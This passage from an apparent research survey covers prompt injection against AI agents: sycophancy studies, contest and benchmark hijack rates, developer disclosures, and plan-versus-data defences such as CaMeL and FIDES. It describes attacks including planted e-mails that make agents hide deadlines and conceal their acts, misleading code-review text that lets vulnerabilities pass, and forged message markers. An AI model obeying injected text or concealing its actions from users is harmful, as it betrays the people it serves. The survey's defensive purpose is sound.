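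The training in all these comparisons changed many things at once. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, came closer to changing sycophancy alone. In three Qwen3.5 models, they first found an internal feature that was more active when a model flattered a user than when it answered the same request independently. They then trained each model on a mix of flattering and ordinary answers while artificially supplying that feature.

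Because the researchers supplied the feature from outside, the model had less need to learn it. When they took the feature away, the model was less sycophantic than one they had trained normally on the same answers. Supplying a moderate amount of the opposite made it more sycophantic. These two methods gave them versions of each model that differed mainly in how readily they flattered.

They tested these versions on 296 plainly harmful requests. In the largest model, sycophancy fell by 53.5 percentage points compared with normal training, but refusals rose by only 1.7. In the smallest, sycophancy fell by 43 points and refusals fell by 7.1. Making the models more sycophantic had little consistent effect on refusals either.

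The results changed when the researchers added a line to each request that appealed to trust or disappointment and urged the model to comply. Normal training on flattering answers had cut refusals of these requests by 7.8 to 27.7 points. Selected versions with less sycophancy recovered more than half of that loss in the mid-sized model and about 95% in the largest, while the smallest refused more than it had originally. The researchers chose some of these versions after trying several recipes, so the direction of the gains is more reliable than their exact size. Sycophancy seems to matter when a request partly asks the model to please the speaker, as in Jannali's conversation with Ash in *Agents of Chaos*.

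These tests counted refusals of harmful requests and did not measure prompt injection. A request to forward an e-mail is not harmful in itself, and a planted e-mail doesn't need flattery or pressure to work.

No published study seems to have made a model more or less sycophantic and then measured how often injected text hijacks it. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, reports a correlation of 0.36 between sycophancy and refusal scores but does not test injection. Wang and colleagues have already varied sycophancy in their models, so they would only need to give those models tools and an inbox containing injected text to run the experiment.

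The closest evidence on whether models defer to outsiders' text comes from code review. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, asked six models to examine 247 files with known vulnerabilities. When the prompt included a claim that the code was free of that type of flaw, the share of files GPT-4o-mini flagged fell from 97.2% to 3.6%. Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell only from 95.7% to 88.8%. GPT-4o-mini had also flagged nearly all of the repaired files under a neutral prompt, so its drop is stronger evidence of suggestibility than of lost skill.

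The same researchers then added misleading descriptions to proposed code changes, as any outside contributor could. Crude descriptions failed, but refined ones got 32 of 33 known vulnerabilities past the review tools, Claude Code and CodeRabbit. Hiding the descriptions from the reviewer restored detection in every affected case. The descriptions misled the reviewer with false claims rather than instructions, so a rule about whose instructions to follow might not have helped. The study shows that deferring to an outsider's account can do damage, but it doesn't compare more and less deferential versions of one model.

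### Following instructions, deferring and persisting

Of the three tendencies people call agreeableness, only instruction-following has direct evidence linking it to injection. When Guo and colleagues changed how one model ranks instructions, its resistance to a fixed set of injections rose from 44% to 100%. Ye and colleagues could predict hijacking from how far a model treated a stranger's request as the user's. In both cases, it mattered which source the model attributed an instruction to, and neither study shows that a general eagerness to follow instructions causes the harm.

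Guo's results also suggest that a model can become more resistant without becoming much less agreeable. The same training slightly lowered the model's user preference score, which could support blaming agreeableness, but the drop was small compared with the gain in resistance, and the model became more helpful on OpenAI's general safety tests. When the researchers left out the tasks that penalise needless refusal, the helpfulness score fell from 0.77 to 0.61 but average resistance to rank conflicts rose only from 94.1% to 95.7%, so making the model less willing to help added very little protection.

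Ravia emphasizes capability in explaining EchoLeak, which fits this evidence if the point is that a successful hijack is more useful to the attacker when the model is more capable. It doesn't follow that more capable models are always easier or harder to hijack. *INFUSE* (2026) finds that greater capability does not by itself make a model robust, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) finds that the model's family and training matter more than its capability.

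There is good evidence that deference causes other failures, such as giving mail to a stranger who openly asks for it, but only indirect evidence that it causes models to obey injections. The evidence for persistence is weaker still, because the *Agent Meltdowns* pilot involved no attacker. A persistent agent may well encounter more injections, but a model that correctly identified the source of each passage could read them all safely.

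## How often current models are hijacked in competitions and benchmarks

In March 2026 the security firm Gray Swan published the results of a contest in which members of the public tried to hijack 13 leading models. They succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In October a team at Vanderbilt University published INFUSE, an automated test of 19 models in which attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average. Developers also publish their own figures, some as low as zero. All of these figures are attack success rates, but each test defines an attempt and a success differently.

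### A contest that required concealment

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes the contest, which lasted three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. The UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, excluding duplicates, of which 8,648 succeeded.

The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18 the agent used tools such as mail or a shop's order system, in 15 it worked on code, and in eight it operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. In one mail scenario, a user asks the agent to check for urgent messages, and the inbox contains a marketing mail written by the participant. The participant tries to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so that the user misses the deadline.

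To win, a participant usually had to make the agent carry out the harmful act without revealing it in its final answer. Software checked for the required tool call, and a language model judged whether the answer concealed the act. The organisers required concealment because users tend to read only the answer, even when the product also shows a long record of tool calls.

The published rates are lower than the rates of hijacking because they count only attempts that also met the concealment standard. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful act in about 16% of attempts and met the concealment standard in about 53% of those cases, which gives the published 8.5%. Opus 4.5 met the standard in 23.7% of such cases, so it must have carried out the harmful act in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its published rate. The difference matters for credentials because a password is exposed once the agent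 sends it out, even if the agent then tells its owner.

Participants saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack, knew exactly which action the agent had to take for the attack to succeed, and could read its response before trying again. An outsider who emails a stranger's assistant usually has none of these advantages. The organisers therefore describe their rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable the models are within a single turn, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

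The rates also average over attackers of very different skill. The total included every attempt, including rough drafts and those by beginners, but a success counted only if the participant submitted it for judging. An expert would succeed more often than the average. Comparisons between models are more reliable, because the organisers hid the models' names and most models faced a similar number of participants, between 130 and 160.

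Participants hijacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results (the organisers left out four from a trial round) and Opus 4.5 in 13. Across all models, attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on tool-using agents, 3.13% on agents operating a computer and 2.51% on coding agents. The lower rate for coding agents may not apply to build pipelines. The organisers suggest that their coding scenarios, based on records of real coding sessions, may have resembled the models' safety training more closely than the others did.

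### Attacks that work on several models

The organisers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5. A company that tests a model only with attacks collected from weaker models will therefore overestimate its safety.

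One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. They led models to treat planted text as privileged instructions, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models identify the source of text largely by how it sounds. The organisers think such attacks exploit something common to how developers train models to follow instructions, because the same text worked on models from different companies.

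Attacks that had hijacked a model did not always work on it a second time. A model's output is partly random, so the same attack may succeed in one run and fail in the next. A single test of an attack is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can resist it.

Two newer results suggest progress. Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest, fell to 16% of the collected attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants had developed some of those attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro, so the comparison favours the newer model. Opus 4.5's rate of 2.5% is more impressive because the collection included attacks written specifically for it.

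### Longer tasks and a fixed set of attacks

*INFUSE* has agents carry out 40 tasks from start to finish, such as debugging a program, organising files or setting up a server. The agent works in an isolated container, and its only tool runs commands. The researchers prepared 56 attacks aimed at stealing credentials, tampering with data, gaining extra permissions, disabling safeguards or corrupting the software that a project depends on. They planted each attack somewhere the agent might look while working, such as a file name, a settings file or another program's output.

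Of the 41,824 attacked runs, 26,220 had no added defence, and the 19.6% average comes from those. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was hijacked most often, at 41.9%, followed by GPT-4o-mini at 33.8%. GPT-5 was at 26.3% and the later GPT-5.4 at 12.6%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano were both at 8.4%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but the researchers warn against reading it as resistance. A spending limit cut the model's runs short, leaving it less time to do anything harmful. A separate software check for concrete traces, such as stolen files or altered credentials, found signs of a successful attack in 11.4% of the model's runs.

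GPT-4o-mini produced the main rates by reading the record of each run and judging whether planted text had influenced the agent's actions. It agreed only moderately with human judges on a sample and tended to miss successful attacks. The software check gave an average of 15.4%, so small differences between models mean little.

No model explicitly refused in more than 1.0% of its runs, but an agent can also resist by ignoring the planted instruction and finishing its task. About four-fifths of the runs ended without a recorded compromise, almost all of them without a refusal. Some of those agents ignored the attack, while others probably failed to comply for other reasons, such as being unable to carry out the instruction. The small Llama 3.2 model finished only 13.8% of its tasks under attack.

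A finished task is no evidence of safety either. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, the highest share of any model, but it was also one of the easiest to hijack. The researchers conclude from the records that GPT-5 often mistook planted instructions for steps the task required and carried them out alongside the real work. The user would have received what they asked for and had little reason to look further.

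Failed attacks can also do damage. Haiku 4.5 mostly resisted the attacks, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 75.0% without them to 52.6% with them.

### What defensive instructions did

The researchers tested five defences on five models, using 20 of the attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. Without a defence, these attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time.

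| Defence | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Instructions warning the model about injected text | 14.3% |
| Markers around outside text, naming its source | 25.7% |
| Rewording outside text before the model reads it | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard, a filter | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard, a filter | 44.0% |

The two filters had little effect, as in Shah's log tests. They were designed for conversations, and a planted line in a settings file doesn't look much like a harmful chat message. Results from rewording varied, and it slightly raised the attack success rate for two of the five models.

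Warning the model took almost no effort to set up and helped most. The warning's effect on useful work depended on the model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's task completion rate rose by 42.4 percentage points with the warning, presumably because planted text distracted it less. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose by 8.6 points. The rate for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, fell by 16.9 points, so part of its added safety may have come from doing less.

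A similar warning failed against Tenet's fake error reports, but Tenet could choose an attack that worked despite the warning, while the Vanderbilt team's attacks were fixed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* points out that defences that stopped every attack in a fixed test have often failed against attackers who adapted to them. The fall from 58.2% to 14.3% is a good reason to add a warning, but an attacker who knew about it might do considerably better than 14.3%.

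### Capability and resistance

Both groups found only a weak tendency for more capable models to resist attacks better. In the contest, the correlation between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, was −0.31. With so few models, chance could easily produce a correlation of that size. The Vanderbilt team found a correlation of −0.28 using MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

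A model's capability is only loosely related to how well it resists attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Because of pairs like this, the contest's organisers put model family and training ahead of capability in explaining resistance. Family and training are hard to separate here, though, because models from one developer tend to share training methods that the developer doesn't publish.

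In the contest, the more capable Claude models were hijacked less often. The hijack rate was 0.5% for Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. This pattern does not hold in every model family, since *INFUSE* found GPT-5 about three times as easy to hijack as the much smaller GPT-5 Nano.

The Vanderbilt team found a somewhat stronger association with the number of steps a model takes. Models that needed more steps for a task when nobody was attacking them also had higher attack success rates, with a correlation of about 0.50. But among runs of the same model, longer ones were no more likely to end in a hijack. The correlation may therefore come from some other trait of models that take many steps, rather than from longer runs giving the agent more chances to read planted text, so limiting the length of a run might not help.

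### Why the two sets of rates don't match

The tests behind the 8.5% and 19.6% figures differ in nearly everything that affects the rate, so the figures don't show that long tasks are more than twice as dangerous as the contest's worst case.

| | Public contest | *INFUSE* |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | People who saw the conversation and could try again | A prepared set of 56 attacks |
| Agent's work | One turn at the end of a prepared conversation | A whole task |
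| Success | A specified act, usually also concealed | Planted text influenced what the agent did |
| Rate is a share of | All attempts, including rough drafts | Runs, one for each pairing of task and attack |

The same model can have very different results in the two tests. Haiku 4.5's hijacking rate was 1.3% in the contest and 8.4% in the automated test. GPT-5 was among the more resistant models in the contest, where it carried out the harmful act in at most 3% of attempts, but it had the fourth-highest rate of the 19 models in the automated test. The contest's organisers switched off step-by-step reasoning in most models, including GPT-5, so that models without the feature could compete fairly. This may partly explain GPT-5's different results.

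Commercial coding agents may be harder to hijack than the same models in a bare test program. The Vanderbilt team took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in their simple test program and repeated them in Claude Code and Codex. Only 102, or 22.4%, succeeded again. Some of that drop is probably chance, since an attack that worked once will often fail when repeated under the same conditions. But in the contest, at least half of the attacks that had broken the more resistant models worked on them again, so chance alone seems unlikely to explain so large a drop.

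### What developers report

Developers test their own models before release, but they disclose very different amounts. In March 2026, VentureBeat compared what three of them had disclosed. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic published attack success rates for each kind of agent and showed how they rose as attempts increased from one to 200. The rates ranged from 0% to 78.6% depending on the setting, so any single number would have been misleading. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI published benchmark scores but nothing on repeated attempts. Google reported that Gemini 3 resisted injection better than its predecessors, but gave no absolute rates.

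Anthropic's later figures are much lower. The Decoder reports that on an injection benchmark run by Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8, 2.6% against Claude Mythos 5 and 2.8% against Claude Fable 5. In a separate test of web-browsing agents, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios.

The 2.0% isn't comparable to Opus 4.5's 0.5% in the public contest, because the 2.0% is the chance of success within 15 attempts and the 0.5% is the chance per attempt. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the attacks a browsing agent might meet, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.3% despite zero successes in the test. The scenarios were limited to attacks people had thought of, so a new kind of attack could succeed more often.

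The more recent Claude models seem to have kept these gains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on the external benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection test in the document, but warns about the model's readiness to follow malicious instructions.

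These documents also bear on whether agreeable models are easier to hijack. Opus 5.5 refused users' malicious requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison, yet matched or beat Opus 5 on the injection tests. Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it could not check, the kind of deference Jannali exploited in *Agents of Chaos*, but it still set the company's record on the injection benchmark. Much else changed between these models, so the comparisons can't show that deference has no effect on susceptibility to injection. They do show that a developer can reduce one weakness while another stays the same or gets worse.

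In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the attack came directly through the chat, but it failed more often when the attack came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The indirect attacks are the ones that matter for an agent reading mail or logs. The Decoder notes that OpenAI had conceded the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

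All of these figures are for models that developers have since replaced or updated. None covers GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 is likely to be fairly resistant too, because resistance improved across several earlier Claude releases, but that trend does not show how resistant the OpenAI and Google models are.

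There are reasons for caution about the improvement. The developer chooses which of its own tests to publish, and its commercial product may include safeguards that a customer who builds an agent from the bare model won't have. Gray Swan also gave each participating developer the contest attacks on its own models so the developer could make them more robust. A model trained on those attacks may do better on similar ones than on new ones.

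### Many attempts at a low rate

A success rate of 0.5% looks close to safe, but an outsider can usually send more than one message. If every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.5%, the chance of at least one successful hijack is about 39% after 100 attempts, 50% after about 138, and 99% after 1,000. A model ten times as resistant, with a rate of 0.05%, would lower the chance after 1,000 attempts to about 39%, but an attacker could offset that with little effort by sending ten times as many e-mails.

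Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate how often repeated attacks succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark of especially strong attacks. Against Opus 4.5, they succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% within ten attempts, close to the measured rate, but over 99% within 100, which is much too high.

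This is probably because some targets are far harder than others. Once the easy ones have been broken, most further attempts are on those where the model nearly always resists. The public contest shows the same pattern. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5. If these had been spread evenly over the 37 scenarios, each with a 0.5% chance of success, about seven scenarios would have remained unbroken, but 24 did. Participants may have given up early on the hardest scenarios, but that probably doesn't explain so large a gap.

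The average rate may not describe any company's agent well. One agent's tools and instructions may make it almost impossible to hijack by a particular route, while another agent with the same model may be hijacked within a few dozen attempts. A company learns more from testing its agent as configured than from a published average.

Attackers learn from earlier attempts, which raises their chance of success as they go on. In the contest, the number of successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. An attacker who can't see how a stranger's assistant responds can sometimes practise on their own copy of the same product.

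The outcomes of attempts against different people are also linked. If 1,000 companies use the same assistant with the same settings, one message may fail at nearly all of them or succeed at many. The formula treats each company as independent, so it doesn't account for the possibility that a single working message could affect hundreds of companies on the same day.

Defenders can also interrupt a series of attempts. A mail provider that notices 50 strange messages from one sender can block that sender. This depends on somebody noticing the failed attempts, and an agent that silently ignores a planted instruction leaves its owner unaware that anyone tried. If the agent also reported the instruction, the owner would have a chance to act before a later attempt succeeded.

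## The CaMeL design for separating plans from data

Even if a model resists 99.5% of injected instructions, an attacker can keep trying. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes CaMeL, a way of building agents that doesn't depend on the model's resistance. A language model writes the agent's plan before reading anything from outside. Ordinary software then carries out the plan and checks where each piece of data is going. In other researchers' tests, very few injected instructions got through, but the agents also completed less work. In two of those tests, they finished fewer than half as many harmless tasks as they did without protection.

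### Willison's two-model proposal

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, asked what kind of assistant a developer could safely build if nobody solved prompt injection. He proposed two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the developer assumes an attacker may take it over at any moment. An ordinary program, the controller, passes work between them and never shows the privileged model anything the quarantined model has written.

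The controller does this with placeholders. If the user wants a summary of the latest e-mail, the privileged model requests the message, and the controller fetches it, stores it under a name such as VAR1 and returns only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1, which the quarantined model writes and the controller stores as VAR2. The privileged model instructs the controller to display VAR2, so the user sees the summary without the privileged model having read it. Willison allowed one exception, for cases where the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model.

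Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker could also use a hijacked summary to trick the user into pasting private data into a website the attacker controls.

The CaMeL paper pointed out another flaw. Willison (2025) said in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that it was new to him. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address. Anyone who can write in the notes may be able to make the quarantined model return a different address. The assistant would then follow the correct plan but send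 the document to the attacker.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a data-flow attack, because it changes what goes into a tool call that the task needs. A control-flow attack adds a tool call that the task does not need. Willison's two models block control-flow attacks, and CaMeL is meant to block both.

### A plan written as a program

CaMeL keeps the two models and replaces the controller with an interpreter, software that runs a program one step at a time. It handles a request as follows:

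1. The privileged model receives the user's request and a description of the tools. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, a language that current models write well.
2. The interpreter runs the program. It makes each tool call and stores the result under a variable's name, without showing the result to the privileged model.
3. When a step requires understanding a text, such as finding an address in an e-mail, the program calls the quarantined model and specifies what form the answer must take.
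4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and its permitted readers. A value made from other values inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool, the values going into it and their tags. The policy allows or refuses the call, and the agent can ask the user to approve a call that the policy has refused.

CaMeL is short for "capabilities for machine learning", and the tags are these capabilities. Unlike Hardy's capabilities, which applied to files, each tag stays attached to a piece of data and records who may receive it. The interpreter can use that record to determine whose authority applies.

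*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) notes that, even without any policies, the fixed program guarantees that untrusted data cannot add a step the privileged model didn't write. The data can still determine which of the program's existing branches the interpreter follows.

The division could also improve privacy. Extracting an address from a message is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model could be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that supplies the privileged model would then see the user's request but none of the mail.

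### Who may receive a value

A simple confidentiality policy needs only the tags that record readers. Let R(x) be the set of people allowed to read x. If the program makes z from x and y, then

R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

where ∩ keeps only the people who are in both sets. The same rule extends to any number of inputs. A call that sends z to a set of recipients T may go ahead only if

T ⊆ R(z)

which means that every recipient must be a permitted reader.

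*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text made from both. The software would let an agent send that text to B, or to B and C. It would block the agent from sending it to B and D, because D may not read the first document.

This rule doesn't depend on what any text says, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording a message. It is also very cautious, because the software can't tell which documents a model drew on. A summary of ten files carries the restrictions of all ten, even if it mentions only one.

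### Where the forwarding request fails

In the earlier example, an agent summarises the morning's inbox, which includes an outsider's message asking it to forward an account-recovery mail. Under CaMeL, the privileged model writes a program that fetches the messages, has the quarantined model summarise them and displays the result. The program is complete before the software fetches the outsider's message. The quarantined model reads the request and may try to follow it, but it can only return text and the program has no step that sends mail, so the request fails before any policy is needed.

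Some other tasks do require the policy. Suppose the user asks the agent to send the summary to a colleague whose address is somewhere in the inbox. The program now includes a step that sends mail. The outsider's message might lead the quarantined model to return the outsider's address instead of the colleague's, and to copy the recovery link into the summary.

If the software tags each message as readable by its sender and recipients, only the user and the service that sent the recovery mail may read it. A summary of the whole inbox may go only to people who could read every message in it, probably just the user. The outsider couldn't read them all, so the interpreter blocks the call.

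The colleague isn't in the set either, so the rule also blocks the legitimate message unless the user approves it. A policy could exempt any address that the user typed in the request, which would let the colleague receive the summary if the user had typed their address. An address taken from the inbox would still be blocked, because its tag would show where it came from.

CaMeL doesn't guarantee that the summary is true. The program that displays the summary must not load images from URLs in it, because those requests could leak data, as in EchoLeak.

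### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark that Debenedetti and others published in 2024. It has 97 harmless tasks in four simulated settings (office work, Slack, banking and travel) and 35 attacker goals. Testers pair tasks with goals from the same setting to make several hundred attacks.

Most outside tests of CaMeL come from researchers presenting a rival defence, who had a reason to emphasise its drawbacks and probably spent less time tuning it than its developers did. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, ran it with policies switched on. For one of their three agent models, 0.4% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 40.4% of the harmless tasks, compared with 87.0% without a defence. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, which completed 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. *SecureClaw*'s own system completed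 59. Tests by He and colleagues also recorded no successful attacks, but CaMeL lost much less useful work, about 20%.

The policies probably account for some of this variation. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that switching on policy checks halved CaMeL's success rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks. A developer can leave the checks off and keep the fixed program, but then nothing checks whether an attacker has changed an address or an amount.

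Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how the fixed program alone affects the success rate. One of them, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on the original CaMeL. They ran CaMeL without policies on five models, using AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Writing a correct program for data that the model has not yet seen is hard, so it makes sense that models that are better at programming lose less.

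The same researchers adapted AgentDojo so that several agents share each task. In that version, CaMeL cut the attack success rate for GPT-4.1 from 36.1% to 0.5%. It made no difference for GPT-5.5, because none of the 949 attacks worked even without a defence. AgentDojo's fixed attacks are now too weak to show what CaMeL adds to a recent model. CaMeL's advantage should appear against attackers who adapt, because a cleverly worded email can't add a step to a finished program.

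CaMeL also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o. An estimate by He and colleagues puts the total at about five times as much. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the design to agents that operate a computer's screen. Running 17 tasks cost $5.40, mostly for the privileged model, because its plan had to cover every situation the agent might meet. Adding a consistency check raised the cost to $11.57.

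### Tasks that no one can plan in advance

He et al. object that CaMeL's privileged model makes its decisions without seeing the data the agent reads. The program it writes can handle alternatives that someone has foreseen. For example, a user can ask the agent to read a web page and write to Alice if the page is in English and to Bob if it isn't. The program then contains both messages, and the page determines only which one the agent sends.

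CaMeL can't handle a request to complete whatever is due today in a to-do list, because the privileged model would have to write the steps without knowing what the tasks are. This example comes from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). An agent investigating a crash has the same difficulty, because it must read the log before it can choose a repair. According to Hempel and colleagues, defences that fix their plan in advance complete almost no work on open-ended tasks.

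AgentDojo scores may therefore overstate performance in everyday use. *AgentDyn* (2026) includes more tasks in which the agent has to adjust as it goes. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, completed 53.4% of tasks under attack on AgentDyn, compared with about 80% on AgentDojo.

Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, relaxes the fixed plan. Its planning model works one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does, and receives tool results directly unless they would make its context less trustworthy or more confidential. The software stores those results in variables and gives the model only the variables' names.

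The planning model can request a hidden value, but from then on the software treats the model's whole context as untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions such as sending mail. An agent could therefore open the to-do list and show the user what is on it, but couldn't carry out the tasks without approval.

The planning model can also send a narrow question to a quarantined model. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit of information, which leaves an attacker little room for instructions. A policy may therefore let the answer influence an action, although the attacker could still make it wrong.

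With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. It completed 8% more tasks with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1, than a basic agent under the same kind of policy enforcement. Without policy checks, attacks succeeded against FIDES too, and CaMeL's fixed program gives more protection. FIDES also tracks only the data that goes directly into a tool call, so someone who can see which tools the agent uses may be able to infer a little about the private data that influenced its choices.

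Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that the usual comparison is unfair to both designs. Researchers count a defended agent as failing if it needs a person's approval, but compare it with an undefended agent that acts without asking, although many real products do ask. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals over the AgentDojo tasks it completed. FIDES needed about 19, with a similar completion rate, because it asked only when an action would break a policy.

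Prudentia, a version of this design, tells the planning model the policies so that it can avoid breaking them. It completed 59.1% of tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the ordinary agent. It can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document. A user could then approve an email containing ten tasks once instead of approving ten actions, but would have to notice if an attacker had added an eleventh.

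This is a good reason to use CaMeL and FIDES in products that already interrupt their users to ask for approval. It's less relevant to an agent that works overnight, when nobody is there to approve its actions.

The 2025 paper *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* is more pessimistic. In the passage Conffab reproduces, the researchers say general-purpose agents probably can't offer reliable safety guarantees while they depend on current language models. They recommend building agents that can do less, and describe patterns that deliberately restrict which tasks an agent can perform. By that standard, an agent's inability to complete an unread to-do list is an intended restriction.

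### Writing the policies

The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users must write policies for what each tool may do with each kind of data, and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that requires this of ordinary users, because he finds Amazon's permission settings hard himself. If the policies are too strict, the agent asks for approval so often that people stop reading the requests. Willison hopes for well-chosen defaults and a clear interface.

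A company may be able to base its confidentiality rules on existing file permissions. These already record who can open each document, and the interpreter could use them as tags. Rules about actions are harder to write, because file permissions don't contain the facts that determine whether an agent should pay an invoice.

CaMeL's policies also apply to only one tool call at a time. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team that wants its agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket before finishing. That rule covers the whole run, so it is hard to express as a check on a single call. A plan that lacks a required approval can also run for a long time, at some expense, before the interpreter blocks the forbidden step.

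CaMeLoT checks the finished program before it runs. If some path through the program breaks a rule, it describes that path to the privileged model, which can then fix the program. An ordinary agent chooses its steps as it goes, so it has no complete plan to check.

Even a well-written policy depends on correct tags. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL's tracking has not been proven to catch every flow of information, and they found cases it misses. For instance, a program can reveal something about a secret by skipping a step, but the interpreter tags only values in the steps it runs. The researchers designed a small programming language for agents and gave a machine-checked proof that, within stated limits, its tracking has no such gaps. An agent written in this language did about as well on the banking tasks as CaMeL without policies, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The proof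 covers only the tracking, so a confidential file that a company tags as public could still leak.

Tags can also get lost between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL without policies, and asked the system to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. A coordinating agent included the summary in its instructions to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated everything it received as its user's request, so it followed instructions planted in the applicant database and e-mailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

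The fix gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter refuses any instruction that contains a tool's output. This reduced the average attack success rate from 0.2% to zero in the researchers' multi-agent version of AgentDojo. It also lowered the task success rate on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

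### False data in a permitted step

An attacker who can't add a step to the plan can still try to supply false information to a step already in it. In July 2026, Choi and colleagues studied a form of this attack that they call agent data injection. Mail software returns a message to an agent with marks that separate the sender's name from the body. The sender's name is trusted data because the mail service supplies it, but the sender can write anything in the body. An attacker can imitate the marks in the body well enough that a model mistakes part of it for a separate message from someone the user trusts.

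Their formula for ordinary injection can be adapted to show the difference. Let T be the trusted data that tools return and U the untrusted data, with I and A again standing for the instructions and the attacker's text. Data injection has worked when

LLM(I, T, U ‖ A) ≈ LLM(I, T ‖ A, U)

The agent now treats the attacker's text as trusted data rather than as part of its instructions. It still does what the user asked, but relies on a false sender, file or record. Training a model to ignore instructions in untrusted text does little to prevent this, because the attacker's text doesn't have to contain instructions.

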